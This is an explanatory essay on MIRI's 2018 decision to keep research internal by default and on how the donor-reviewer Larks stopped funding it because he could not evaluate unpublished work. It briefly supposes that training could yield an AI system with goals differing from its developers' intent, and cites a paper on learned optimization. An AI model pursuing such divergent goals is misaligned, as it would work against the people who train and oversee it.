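# Larks on MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy and the problem of evaluating secret research

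## MIRI, its donors and Larks' yearly reviews before the policy

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small charity in Berkeley, California, doing research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. It relied on donations, and donors could read much of what it found. But in November its blog post *2018 update* (2018) announced that results would stay internal by default. The policy put Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly review comparing AI safety charities for donors, in a difficult position, and he stopped giving to MIRI after years of donating.

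### The charity and its research

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the charity in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but its staff spent several years mostly writing and arguing about the dangers of advanced AI and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. According to Open Philanthropy's explanation of its first grant to MIRI, the charity took its present name and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, became one of MIRI's main backers.

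MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) counts 745 contributors in 2017, who gave about $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the previous year's total. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million that year. Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the donations, after a boom in prices. Three donors gave roughly half the total: Open Philanthropy ($1.25 million), an anonymous donor ($1.01 million) and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum (about $765,000). The rest came from more than 700 people and groups, few of whom could have commissioned an expert to read the research for them.

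MIRI was best known for agent foundations, mathematical work on how to model an agent that reasons and makes decisions. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained the idea with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can use the description as a standard for their practical shortcuts to approximate. Without it, they would have little reason to trust a shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence before anyone built a machine smarter than people, because a mistake at that point could be catastrophic.

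Existing theories of ideal reasoning describe the wrong kind of agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold all of it in his head and never has to think about himself. Standard theory describes agents like him well, but all real agents are like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter herself and can break.

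One of their puzzles concerns an agent that cares only about money, knows its own program, and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seemingly sound rule can lead the agent to take the five. Suppose it found a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". It would then take the five, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of some statement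 would make it true, you can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

A logician can check that argument, but it is much harder to tell whether it matters for the AI systems that companies will build, and no experiment available at the time would have settled that question. Larks wrote in his 2017 review that the work required considerable faith in MIRI's long-term vision and rarely had a more immediate use, which made it "hard to independently judge the quality".

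Larks admitted he was an amateur at evaluating MIRI's research, but professionals did little better. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five, four of which had been written up. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics divided those four among themselves. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and then everyone except the outside academics met for a day to compare impressions. They found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also thought it especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the neural-network approach that already dominated the field.

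MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been correct, but it also meant that a bad review was weaker evidence for donors than it would normally be. Open Philanthropy doubted that it had fully understood the work, and noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most favourable. It gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year.

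The fifth result, on logical induction, had not yet been written up. MIRI presented it in person and asked for confidentiality, so no outside academic reviewed it. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too laborious to work out, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. The solution treats the probabilities as prices in a market for contracts that pay out if a statement is true, and requires that traders cannot exploit the market very far. After the paper came out, one respected machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, which more than doubled the yearly sum. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

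### How Larks chose where to give

Larks published his first review in December 2016. As far as he knew, nobody else had compared the AI safety charities with each other, and he complained that Open Philanthropy had not tried to in its long assessment of MIRI. He likened his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst looking at possible investments. His own background was in institutional investment, and he wrote the reviews around a day job.

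Larks gathered the papers each organisation had produced over the year and read as many as he could. For each paper, he asked what it added and whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. When several organisations shared a paper, he divided the credit, usually giving most of it to the first author's employer. He then compared each organisation's total output with its budget to estimate roughly what the average dollar had bought, and considered whether the next dollar would buy more or less. GiveWell can count years of life saved, but nobody can measure how far a theorem lowers the risk from AI, so the last step was always his own judgement.

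From 2018 he also estimated runway, or how long a charity could keep going on the money it had. He divided cash and promised grants by the next year's budget, after subtracting from that budget any yearly funding already committed. Simply dividing MIRI's 2016 reserves of $2.4 to $2.6 million by its budget of about $2 million gives 1.2 to 1.3 years. Larks treated runway as a measure of urgency and thought a year was plenty. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) had just raised its own target from one year to a year and a half. Charities like reserves because donors are fickle. Larks disliked them partly for the same reason, since an organisation with money in the bank has less need to convince anyone that its work is worth funding and can more easily "go rogue".

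Larks relied heavily on past output, though he knew this was unfair to new organisations, whose value lies mostly in the future. He thought new organisations should get their money from people who know them well. As they build a record that strangers can check, they can draw on larger pools of money from less expert donors, much as a start-up eventually sells shares to the public. In his 2019 review he contrasted this with the approach of funders in the San Francisco Bay Area, who in his view looked for a brilliant person who "gets it" and backed him. He granted that this had some merit, but worried that it rewarded good talkers and the funder's own friends. He thought even insiders should pay more attention to results.

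Larks disclosed that he had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had once applied for a job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and knew people at most of the organisations he covered. In 2017 the only one where he knew nobody was the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute, a very small group, and he suggested that readers worried about bias should give it extra weight. His only financial tie to MIRI was as a donor, and he showed the charities drafts of what he had written about them.

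Larks printed his conclusions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so that "MIRI" becomes "ZVEV". Anyone can restore the text by applying the cipher again, which free websites do instantly. Larks wanted readers to weigh the evidence and reach their own view before they saw his, and the cipher stopped them from reading his by accident.

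The decoded conclusions of the first two reviews favored MIRI. In 2016 Larks donated to both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, giving somewhat more to MIRI. Of the five papers he thought most valuable that year, MIRI produced two, including the one on logical induction, and contributed to a third. He was more confident that the Future of Humanity Institute's work would prove useful. But he believed that nobody else would do MIRI's kind of research if MIRI didn't, and that MIRI's work was more vital if it was right about the problem.

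The case for MIRI was weaker by 2017, because it had no new paper to match logical induction and Larks would not credit the same paper two years running. When he asked MIRI for its main achievements, it pointed him largely to posts on its research forum. He regarded these as work in progress and declined to score them until someone wrote them up as papers, but he admitted that a reader who did count them would think MIRI's output had held up or even grown. He warned that if MIRI carried on this way, it might do a lot of valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside". He still gave it a significant donation, calling its research a long shot that was basically irreplaceable.

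The method depended on having research to read, and Larks had already met two organisations that gave him nothing to score, though neither claimed that its work was too dangerous to show him. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, had no research on its website when he looked in 2016. He called this disappointing, said that in general research should be as open as possible, and encouraged the centre to publish so that he could consider it for future donations. The following year the Future of Humanity Institute asked him to leave it out. He did, although he thought the institute would otherwise have been a strong candidate.

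### New research in 2017

MIRI held work back because research on making AI systems safe can also advance their capabilities, meaning what the systems are able to do. Someone who works out how a system reasons, in order to make it safe, may also have worked out how to make it more powerful. A true finding whose spread could do harm is called an information hazard, and an alignment insight that also advances capabilities is the standard example in this field.

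By the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in all areas, might arrive sooner than they had supposed. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced new and very preliminary lines of safety research. The staff could not tell how much this work might also advance AI capabilities, so they planned to keep it private until at least late 2017. In the autumn they would reconsider how much effort to give it and whether to make any of it public. The new research relied much more on programming and experiment than agent foundations did, and MIRI began hiring software engineers for it. By December MIRI hoped to add about ten research staff in two years and expected its budget to grow from roughly $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019.

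None of this suggested that MIRI would stop publishing research. In the same spring announcement, MIRI rated the progress it expected on its public problems and promised more accessible introductions to the work, though it forecast fewer new results than in the two previous years. In the December fundraiser, it told donors it was exploring new directions "while also continuing to push on our agent foundations agenda". Larks wrote a year later that his understanding at around that time was that the secret research would come largely on top of the existing programmes, and that he had not expected those programmes to become secret too. But in November 2018 MIRI wrote that it had been withholding more and more of its results since early 2017.

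## MIRI's reasons for keeping results internal

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced the policy, which he called "nondisclosed-by-default", on 22 November 2018. Soares (2018) wrote that most results found at MIRI "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those ...". MIRI would usually make such a decision because it expected a specific safety benefit from the release. Most scientists, by contrast, release their results unless they have a reason not to.

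Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because other researchers could learn from its consequences. In his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2018) reported that many AI researchers were privately considering when to stop publishing certain work. OpenAI had predicted in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement as *On MIRI's new research directions* on LessWrong, a forum used by many people interested in AI alignment. The post drew 12 comments, mostly friendly, and nobody from MIRI replied.

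MIRI continued to publish some of its agent foundations work, but the policy made its progress harder to judge from the public record. Scott Garrabrant, who led that work, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 on five groups of problems. The published work fell short of his predictions for three of them. In its review of the year, MIRI explained that it had kept more research private than Garrabrant expected, and warned readers not to judge its overall progress by this comparison. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose.

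### What MIRI disclosed about the new research

Soares outlined the 2017 research directions but withheld the technical details. The directions grew out of ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had developed separately, and Fallenstein had started a forerunner about three years before. The researchers were building software to test their intuitions, along with tools for running such tests quickly.

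One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. In gradient descent, a computer measures how wrong the network's answers are and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The resulting network can work very well without anyone knowing how. MIRI wanted a method that would apply just as widely but produce systems that people could understand and direct, even if it was slower or harder to use. The researchers were also looking for parts of thinking that could be transparent without a return to the hand-written rules of early AI, and they were experimenting with alignment problems deeper than any that people had yet set up on a computer.

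MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Before a Haskell program runs, the computer checks that its parts fit together. Soares said one attraction of the job was the clear feedback researchers could get from this check. MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer, in 2018. Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up the research, which had previously depended on an unusual kind of mathematician.

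He did not expect outsiders to be impressed, since the new methods would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. He thought anyone unimpressed by MIRI's earlier theories would probably be unimpressed by this work too. Charlie Steiner, commenting under *On MIRI's new research directions*, doubted the central aim. He argued that any system that can recognise a cat will be complicated, whatever it is made of. He imagined building one from small reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, and guessed that people still wouldn't understand the result. He could not tell what "designed for transparency and alignability" meant in practice, and the public description does not explain it.

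### Deconfusion

The old and new research shared a purpose that MIRI called deconfusion. Soares defined it as making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians, such as Georg Cantor, had worked out. Others took up the term, and LessWrong's *Deconfusion*, a page collecting posts on the idea, now applies it to any subject.

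Soares thought alignment research was still at a muddled stage. For example, a chess program seems safe partly because it reasons only about a chessboard, and some dangers seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world. But what does it mean to reason about the real world? It can't require a correct picture of physics, since ancient people reasoned well about the world without one. Perhaps the system must contain a small model of reality, but then why would a hunter-gatherer's ideas about a forest full of spirits count as one when a chessboard doesn't? Soares suspected that these were the wrong questions, and said he could not yet name the right ones.

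He worried that developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without answering them. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it worked, and humans want things like ice cream and birth control, which often work against the spread of their genes. Training by gradient descent might likewise produce a powerful system whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained it for.

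Progress of this kind is hard to show anyone. In December, MIRI (2019) quoted an example from Soares in which researchers might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all needed order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked. He admitted this was extremely abstract. He had also written in the 2018 announcement that, for the time being, the case for MIRI's results rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

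Outsiders could still help with deconfusion when they had something to read. John Maxwell, another LessWrong commenter, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it to mean an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, which Maxwell considered rather different.

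### Time, and the use of unfinished ideas

Soares prefaced his reasons by saying that he was trying to convey what he believed, but not necessarily why. He did not claim that any rational person in his position would choose the same policy.

Soares's first reason was that explaining MIRI's research and defending its staff's intuitions to a wide audience would slow them down. MIRI saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and many of its staff were alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning, so they wanted to spend their time on research. Soares also thought that most of the work people were doing out of concern about AGI was already aimed at persuading others or building up the field, so MIRI would add more by working directly on the technical problem.

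Soares doubted that outsiders would lose much. He gave the example of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares considered MIRI's current research to be at the notebook stage, and he kept meeting people who had read its papers and badly misunderstood their purpose. But in Soares's own account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, which weakens his argument. Early notes may be useless to nearly everyone and still matter enormously to one reader, and the writer can't know in advance who that will be. Soares accepted that the policy would hurt collaboration with the few outsiders working on the same confusions, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

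Donald Hobson made a similar point on LessWrong about people who had not yet entered the field. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, both to learn and to find out whether they were suited to it. If papers took too long to write, he suggested, MIRI could post rough scraps once it was confident they were safe, and dedicated readers would still read them. This seems a good answer to the argument that writing up results takes too much time. Being too busy to write papers is hardly a reason to keep existing notes from people who want them, so to justify doing that, MIRI needed to show that sharing the notes could do harm.

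### Two kinds of insight

Soares used two analogies to explain the possible harm. The harmless case is interval arithmetic. Computers usually store a number with a small rounding error, and these errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead. For example, if a number is between 3.9 and 4.1, the computer calculates that its square root is between about 1.97 and 2.03. The user knows how large the error could be, but the calculation runs no faster, so the method's discoverer could publish it without fear of speeding up AI. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible and encourage the people building powerful AI to use them.

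The worrying case is probability theory, which was central, along with statistics, to how researchers discovered machine learning and still shapes how people in the field understand their algorithms. Probability theory can't recognise a cat on its own, and a programmer can build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. Someone who published the basic ideas long ago could not have foreseen their role in machine learning. A good theory of how to direct a powerful system might likewise suggest new ways to build one, which would make it much less clear that MIRI should publish.

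Soares did not think MIRI could tell which kind of insight it had found, because the danger lies less in the insight itself than in what other people may develop from it five or ten years later. Seeming too abstract to be useful does not make an idea safer, since probability theory once seemed that way too. He concluded that MIRI should delay releasing results, possibly for a very long time. Waiting would let it make a better-informed decision, and it could also choose its audience, for instance by showing a result only to other closed safety groups. But he acknowledged that a long wait leaves others less time to build on a finding and makes it more likely that somebody will waste effort rediscovering it.

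Publishing would be less dangerous if AGI were close. If deep learning was already on the brink of it, capabilities researchers would have little time or need to absorb MIRI's ideas, and most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares would not commit to a course that was safe only if they were short. This fits a little awkwardly with his appeal to haste, because MIRI had the most reason to hurry, and the least reason to keep quiet, if AGI was near. Doing some of both is reasonable when timelines are uncertain, but a long delay in publishing would still do the most harm if AGI was near, which was the possibility that made MIRI hurry.

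The fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence is the reason that has lasted best in MIRI's own account. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in 2025 that the organisation had closed its research by default because of this fear. He added that it was not why MIRI did not publish full lists of its outputs and spending.

### Thinking behind closed doors

The same fear affected researchers before they had anything to publish. Soares reported that many of them, himself included, flinched away from new ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet worked out. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the announcement that the staff had checked "paranoidly" that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, though it involved no practical engineering. Soares argued that people who look only for ideas that are certainly safe to share rule out many that are probably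 safe, and that these may include most of the deep ones.

MIRI had tried research retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing said there would be shared outside without a lengthy process. Researchers told Soares that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged further. The new policy extended this arrangement to the whole organisation, so colleagues could share an idea at once and decide later whether to make it public. The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of the researchers' own impressions, and a session that feels freer may not produce better ideas.

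This argument most surprised Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, and he asked whether it matched other people's experience. David Manheim said it did. He wrote that people working on biosecurity face a similar problem, because publicly discussing how to prevent an attack might give somebody the idea to carry one out. He added that having to separate what you think about from what you can discuss "imposes a real cost".

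Pace also liked the idea that privacy helps people concentrate, which Soares had called only a minor consideration. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone with giving him the confidence to ignore prevailing opinion, while more brilliant contemporaries stayed within it. This is a single example, and mathematicians who worked alone without success are less likely to be quoted. Pace thought the policy "quite sensible" for an organisation that cared only about research progress, but very bad as a way of building a field.

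### The price MIRI expected to pay

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would do less to speed up others' work and get less useful feedback from them. Donors would see less of the work, so they would find it harder to know whether it was worth supporting. Keeping secrets would also cause social difficulties and extra administration.

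He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. MIRI would try to make up for some of the damage to recruitment. He was not very worried about failing to speed up other people's research, but TurnTrout, a reader planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals and effects, wrote that it would be frustrating to spend it duplicating what MIRI already knew. John Maxwell gave some reason to welcome duplication, citing an account of NASA having three teams write the same software independently so that the other two could outvote one team's mistake. Separate safety teams might catch each other's errors in the same way, but someone would eventually have to compare their work, which is impossible while one team's results are secret.

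Soares thought MIRI would probably face the policy's other drawbacks in full, including the drawback for donors. He judged this acceptable because MIRI no longer saw outreach as its particular strength and because money was less of a constraint than before, though still something of one. Overall, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. Donors could not easily check that forecast, since most of the evidence for it would also be internal. None of the LessWrong commenters raised this problem, but Larks did the following month.

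## Larks' argument that he could not fund what he could not read

Larks published his third review in December 2018, a month after MIRI's announcement. He judged charities by what they published, and as far as he could see MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year. The exceptions were mostly explanations and arguments. He found *Embedded Agency* a very intuitive account of the problems MIRI was working on, but wrote that little of it would be new to anyone who had worked through the earlier papers. He enjoyed *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue in which Yudkowsky defends MIRI's seemingly indirect approach, but wasn't sure it would convince outsiders. Meanwhile, MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

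Larks knew of at least one thing MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010, for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten about it. But donors still have plenty to judge when a charity withholds one finding and publishes the rest. He called the new situation "very awkward to deal with".

### Two bad options

Larks thought openness was clearly best for a lot of safety research. He also agreed with MIRI that researchers should not publish work that might advance capabilities or cause other harm. Together, these views left funders with two bad options.

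If funders refuse to pay for research they can't read, they give researchers a financial reason to reveal hazards. That pressure may be strongest where disclosure does the most damage, since dangerous results are often impressive. But if funders pay anyone who says their work is important and must be secret, they invite abuse by "charlatans", or by people who are just slacking off. Larks even wondered whether it was a good idea to publicise that somebody else was doing secret research. He reprinted this passage almost word for word in every review up to 2021 and never offered a general solution.

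Larks conceded that the field had enough information hazards that secrecy might be necessary, and that MIRI was the sort of organisation you would expect to need it. He also accepted a version of Soares's argument that the expectation of publishing can distort research from the start. He wrote that without secrecy, researchers might prudently avoid risky subjects, just as people in business no longer put sensitive information in emails. If saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and he wasn't sure anybody was much better placed than MIRI.

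A donor could accept all of this and still have no idea whether MIRI's research was going well. Larks pointed out that a group might publish nothing for many other reasons. It might have failed to produce anything publishable. Its members might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets. Or they might be doing bad things and not want to get caught. He did not accuse MIRI of any of these, but an outsider would have trouble telling such a group from one that was rightly keeping valuable research secret.

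Self-deception seems the hardest of these to rule out, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Larks noted that MIRI's staff had been very generous with their time in trying to help him understand their work. That is some evidence against fraud, but much weaker evidence against a shared mistake, since people who wrongly believe they have made a discovery will also describe it sincerely and at length.

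Larks also worried that secrecy would hurt the field. In his model of how AI safety succeeds, researchers identify interesting problems, which attract people who can't resist a puzzle. Solving some of these problems gives the field credibility and prestige, which attracts more people. If the best solutions stay hidden, the field looks unproductive, and talented newcomers may work on something else.

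One LessWrong commenter found it funny that people suggested MIRI might have no good research and then complained that it was hiding the best research in the field. But somebody who didn't know whether MIRI's secret work was good could consistently worry that the field was losing its best advertisement if it was, and that donors were wasting their money if it wasn't.

### What a donor can learn from silence

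An example with invented numbers, not Larks' own, illustrates how a nondisclosure policy affects a donor's evidence. Suppose there are 100 research groups, half of them productive. A productive group publishes nothing in 10% of years, and an unproductive group publishes nothing in 60% of years. In a typical year, 5 productive groups and 30 unproductive ones publish nothing. A donor who starts out 50% confident that a particular group is productive should lower that estimate to 5 in 35, or about 14%, if the group publishes nothing that year, and raise it to 45 in 65, or about 69%, if it does publish.

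Now suppose that all 100 groups keep their results internal as a matter of policy. Productive and unproductive groups are equally silent, so the donor learns nothing from the silence and the estimate stays at 50%. This is partly in MIRI's favour, because a donor who treated its silence like an ordinary group's and lowered the estimate to 14% would be making a mistake.

Under the policy, the estimate stays at 50% year after year. Without it, and if each year is independent of the last, two years without publications would lower the estimate to about 3%, and two years with them would raise it to about 84%. The donor would soon have a fairly good idea of which kind of group this was just from noticing whether it published anything. Larks read the papers, so he stood to lose more information than this.

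The estimate stays at exactly 50% only if productive and unproductive groups are equally likely to adopt such a policy. Larks' fear of charlatans is a reason to doubt that, because a group with nothing to show has more to gain from secrecy. If unproductive groups were twice as likely to adopt the policy, the announcement alone should lower the donor's estimate from 50% to 33%. But groups that keep making powerful discoveries also have a special reason to adopt it, and they are productive by definition. It's hard to say which effect is bigger.

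Larks had donated to MIRI for years, and his confidence in it was well above 50% when it announced the policy. But he had gained that confidence by reading agent foundations papers, and much of the new research was writing software, so success at the older work was only a rough guide to success at the new. He could give elsewhere without deciding that MIRI was unproductive, because his opinion of another charity could rise as he read its papers while his opinion of MIRI was stuck.

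### Three remedies

Larks considered some arrangements that might let donors fund secret research safely. One was to leave it to "impeccably deontologically moral people", whose moral code donors understood and trusted. A deontologist, roughly, keeps to moral rules even when breaking one seems likely to do more good. Presumably the appeal is that such a person would not mislead donors for a greater cause, though honest people can still be wrong about the value of their own research. Larks wrote that unfortunately he did not think this described MIRI. He thought the same of many other organisations, so he meant it as a criticism only for readers who had held MIRI to a higher standard. He gave no examples of bad behaviour, which makes his judgement hard to assess.

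Another possibility was for major donors to become insiders, who would read the secret work and check that it deserved support. They could then vouch for MIRI to small donors, or MIRI could decide that it no longer needed small donors. Larks joked that if MIRI was doing this, it was keeping the arrangement secret from him, which was perhaps reassuring about its ability to keep secrets. But small donors gain nothing from such an inspection if they don't know about it.

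This arrangement also fits badly with Larks' view that charities should rely less on insiders' money as they mature. MIRI was 18 years old and had one of the largest budgets in the field, but it was returning to a stage where only insiders could judge it.

For the last remedy, Larks asked only whether donors could perhaps hope that MIRI's employees would leak any wrongdoing but not information hazards, and he did not elaborate. Employees would have to be disloyal about misconduct but completely discreet about research, and outsiders could not tell whether a lack of leaks meant that there was no misconduct or that the staff were loyal. Such leaks would also expose only misconduct, so donors would not learn from them whether researchers had found nothing or overrated what they had found.

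### The decision in 2018

In the encoded conclusion, Larks wrote that he had donated to MIRI consistently for many years because its work was groundbreaking and very hard to replace. But he then wrote, "I cannot in good faith do so this year given their lack of disclosure". He added that MIRI already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other organisation, except perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute.

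MIRI had told Larks that its reserves would last about 18 months, and he normally thought a year was plenty. A commenter objected that a charity with twelve months of money and one fundraising drive a year would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks conceded that 18 months, about what MIRI had, might be a more reasonable threshold. He used 18 months in his 2019 review. There he also repeated his sentence about disclosure word for word, but he mentioned only MIRI's "quite large" budget, not its reserves.

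The table gives MIRI's finances as Larks reported them. The runway figures are his own estimates, except in 2018, when he used MIRI's.

| Review | Spent that year | Budget for the next year | Cash and pledges | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $4.8 million | not stated | about 1.5 years |
| 2019 | $6.0 million | $6.8 million | $9.35 million | 1.4 years |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | $6.5 million | $13.38 million | 2.1 years |
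| 2021 | about $7.5 million | about $6 million | about $30 million | about 5 years |

Financial reserves don't seem to have decided where Larks donated, at least in the early years. In 2019 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, had enough money for about 2.2 years, considerably more than MIRI. Larks noted that this made a donation to CHAI less urgent, but he still gave to the group, whose work he could read.

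MIRI's reserves also made his refusal less dangerous. A charity about to run out of money might be tempted to publish something hazardous to win back donors. MIRI had a year and a half of funding and hundreds of other donors, so losing Larks put it under very little pressure. The pressure would have been much greater if all its donors had done the same.

In 2018 Larks gave to CHAI and to the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute. He had not looked at CHAI in detail before, and the quality and volume of its work impressed him. He compared the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, since both covered several kinds of catastrophe and mostly wrote about strategy. The institute had arguably produced as much on a much smaller budget. He could not have made this kind of comparison for MIRI, because he could see its spending but only a fraction of its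 output.

Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers retrospectively for useful work. He disliked a system in which donors paid in advance for uncertain output. Researchers would not have to apply and would only need to have done something good. A donor who pays this way doesn't need to trust promises, but he does have to see the work eventually, and Soares had warned that MIRI might hold results back for a very long time.

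### The later reviews

By December 2019 Larks' opinion had not changed significantly, and he repeated most of the argument more briefly. The only remedy he kept was the researchers of impeccable morals. He also added a reply to the thought that MIRI's staff were too clever to be wasting their time. Their apparent intelligence suggested to him that they at least believed their work was important and interesting, but he pointed out that history had plenty of "talented reclusive teams" that had spent years on pointless work, cut off from everyone else. He named none of these teams, and it would be useful to know how often reclusive teams succeed. Still, the remark shows that he worried about sincere failure as well as fraud.

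Larks had a small piece of evidence that MIRI's isolation was already a problem. Two academic philosophers, Wolfgang Schwarz and Will MacAskill, had criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose when others may be running or predicting its reasoning. Larks thought their objections to the theory failed, which he counted in MIRI's favour. But Schwarz and MacAskill convinced him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were attacking, and he thought secrecy had probably made this isolation worse. MIRI suggested he mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had recently accepted one of its decision theory papers. Schwarz and MacAskill could point out the misunderstandings only because MIRI had published the work, and outsiders could not do the same for its secret research.

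Larks thought highly of some of the work MIRI released that year. He called *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that develop goals of their own, excellent. One excellent paper, which MIRI researchers wrote with people from other organisations, was little to show for $6 million of spending, but the comparison was unfair if MIRI had other good results it had not published. Larks could not tell whether it did, and he put little weight on MIRI's own account of its progress.

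In 2019 Larks planned to give to CHAI again, to Ought (another technical safety research organisation) and to the Global Catastrophic Risks Institute, even though the institute's output had fallen. He conceded that the fall might be an accident of timing, but wanted to see more the following year. In 2020 the institute was no longer among the charities he planned to support. He could be patient with it for a year because he would be able to check whether its output recovered, whereas he could not have checked MIRI's output to decide when to stop being patient.

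He also gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. In 2018 he had declined to donate through another grantmaker because he preferred to evaluate the options himself. But the fund could reach small projects that he could not, and one of its managers, Oliver Habryka, had published long explanations of its grants. So Larks was willing to let someone else choose for him when he could read their reasoning.

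In one sentence of his 2020 review, Larks wrote that MIRI's secrecy policy had some strong arguments behind it but made MIRI very difficult for him to evaluate. In the encoded conclusion, he wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel had ranked it third by citations in technical AI safety between 2016 and 2020. But Larks could not support funding a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence. He planned a significant donation to CHAI, another to the Long-Term Future Fund, and probably one to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides practical help to university research groups.

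By the time of the 2021 review, MIRI had announced that the research it began in 2017 was a disappointment. This hardly changed Larks' opinion, because he had never given MIRI much credit for secret work. He gave to the Long-Term Future Fund that year despite its weak public disclosure, because its managers had privately told him enough. His readers couldn't check what they had told him, and he warned readers not to treat his choice as a recommendation, since he now had many conflicts of interest that he could not individually disclose.

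## Whether others could vouch for the work, and how it turned out

Four days after announcing the policy, MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser. It aimed to raise enough each year to pay for the next, and had taken in about $4.3 million by late November (MIRI, 2018). It needed $500,000 more to cover the $4.8 million it expected to spend in 2019, or $1.2 million more to cover $5.5 million, the top of its range of estimates. In the final count, 345 donors gave $946,981 (MIRI, 2018), which met the first target but not the second.

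These figures can't show how many donors left because of the policy. The cryptocurrency boom behind much of the giving in 2017 had ended, which would probably have reduced donations anyway. But a group of professional poker players was offering to match up to $200,000 in gifts to MIRI and another charity.

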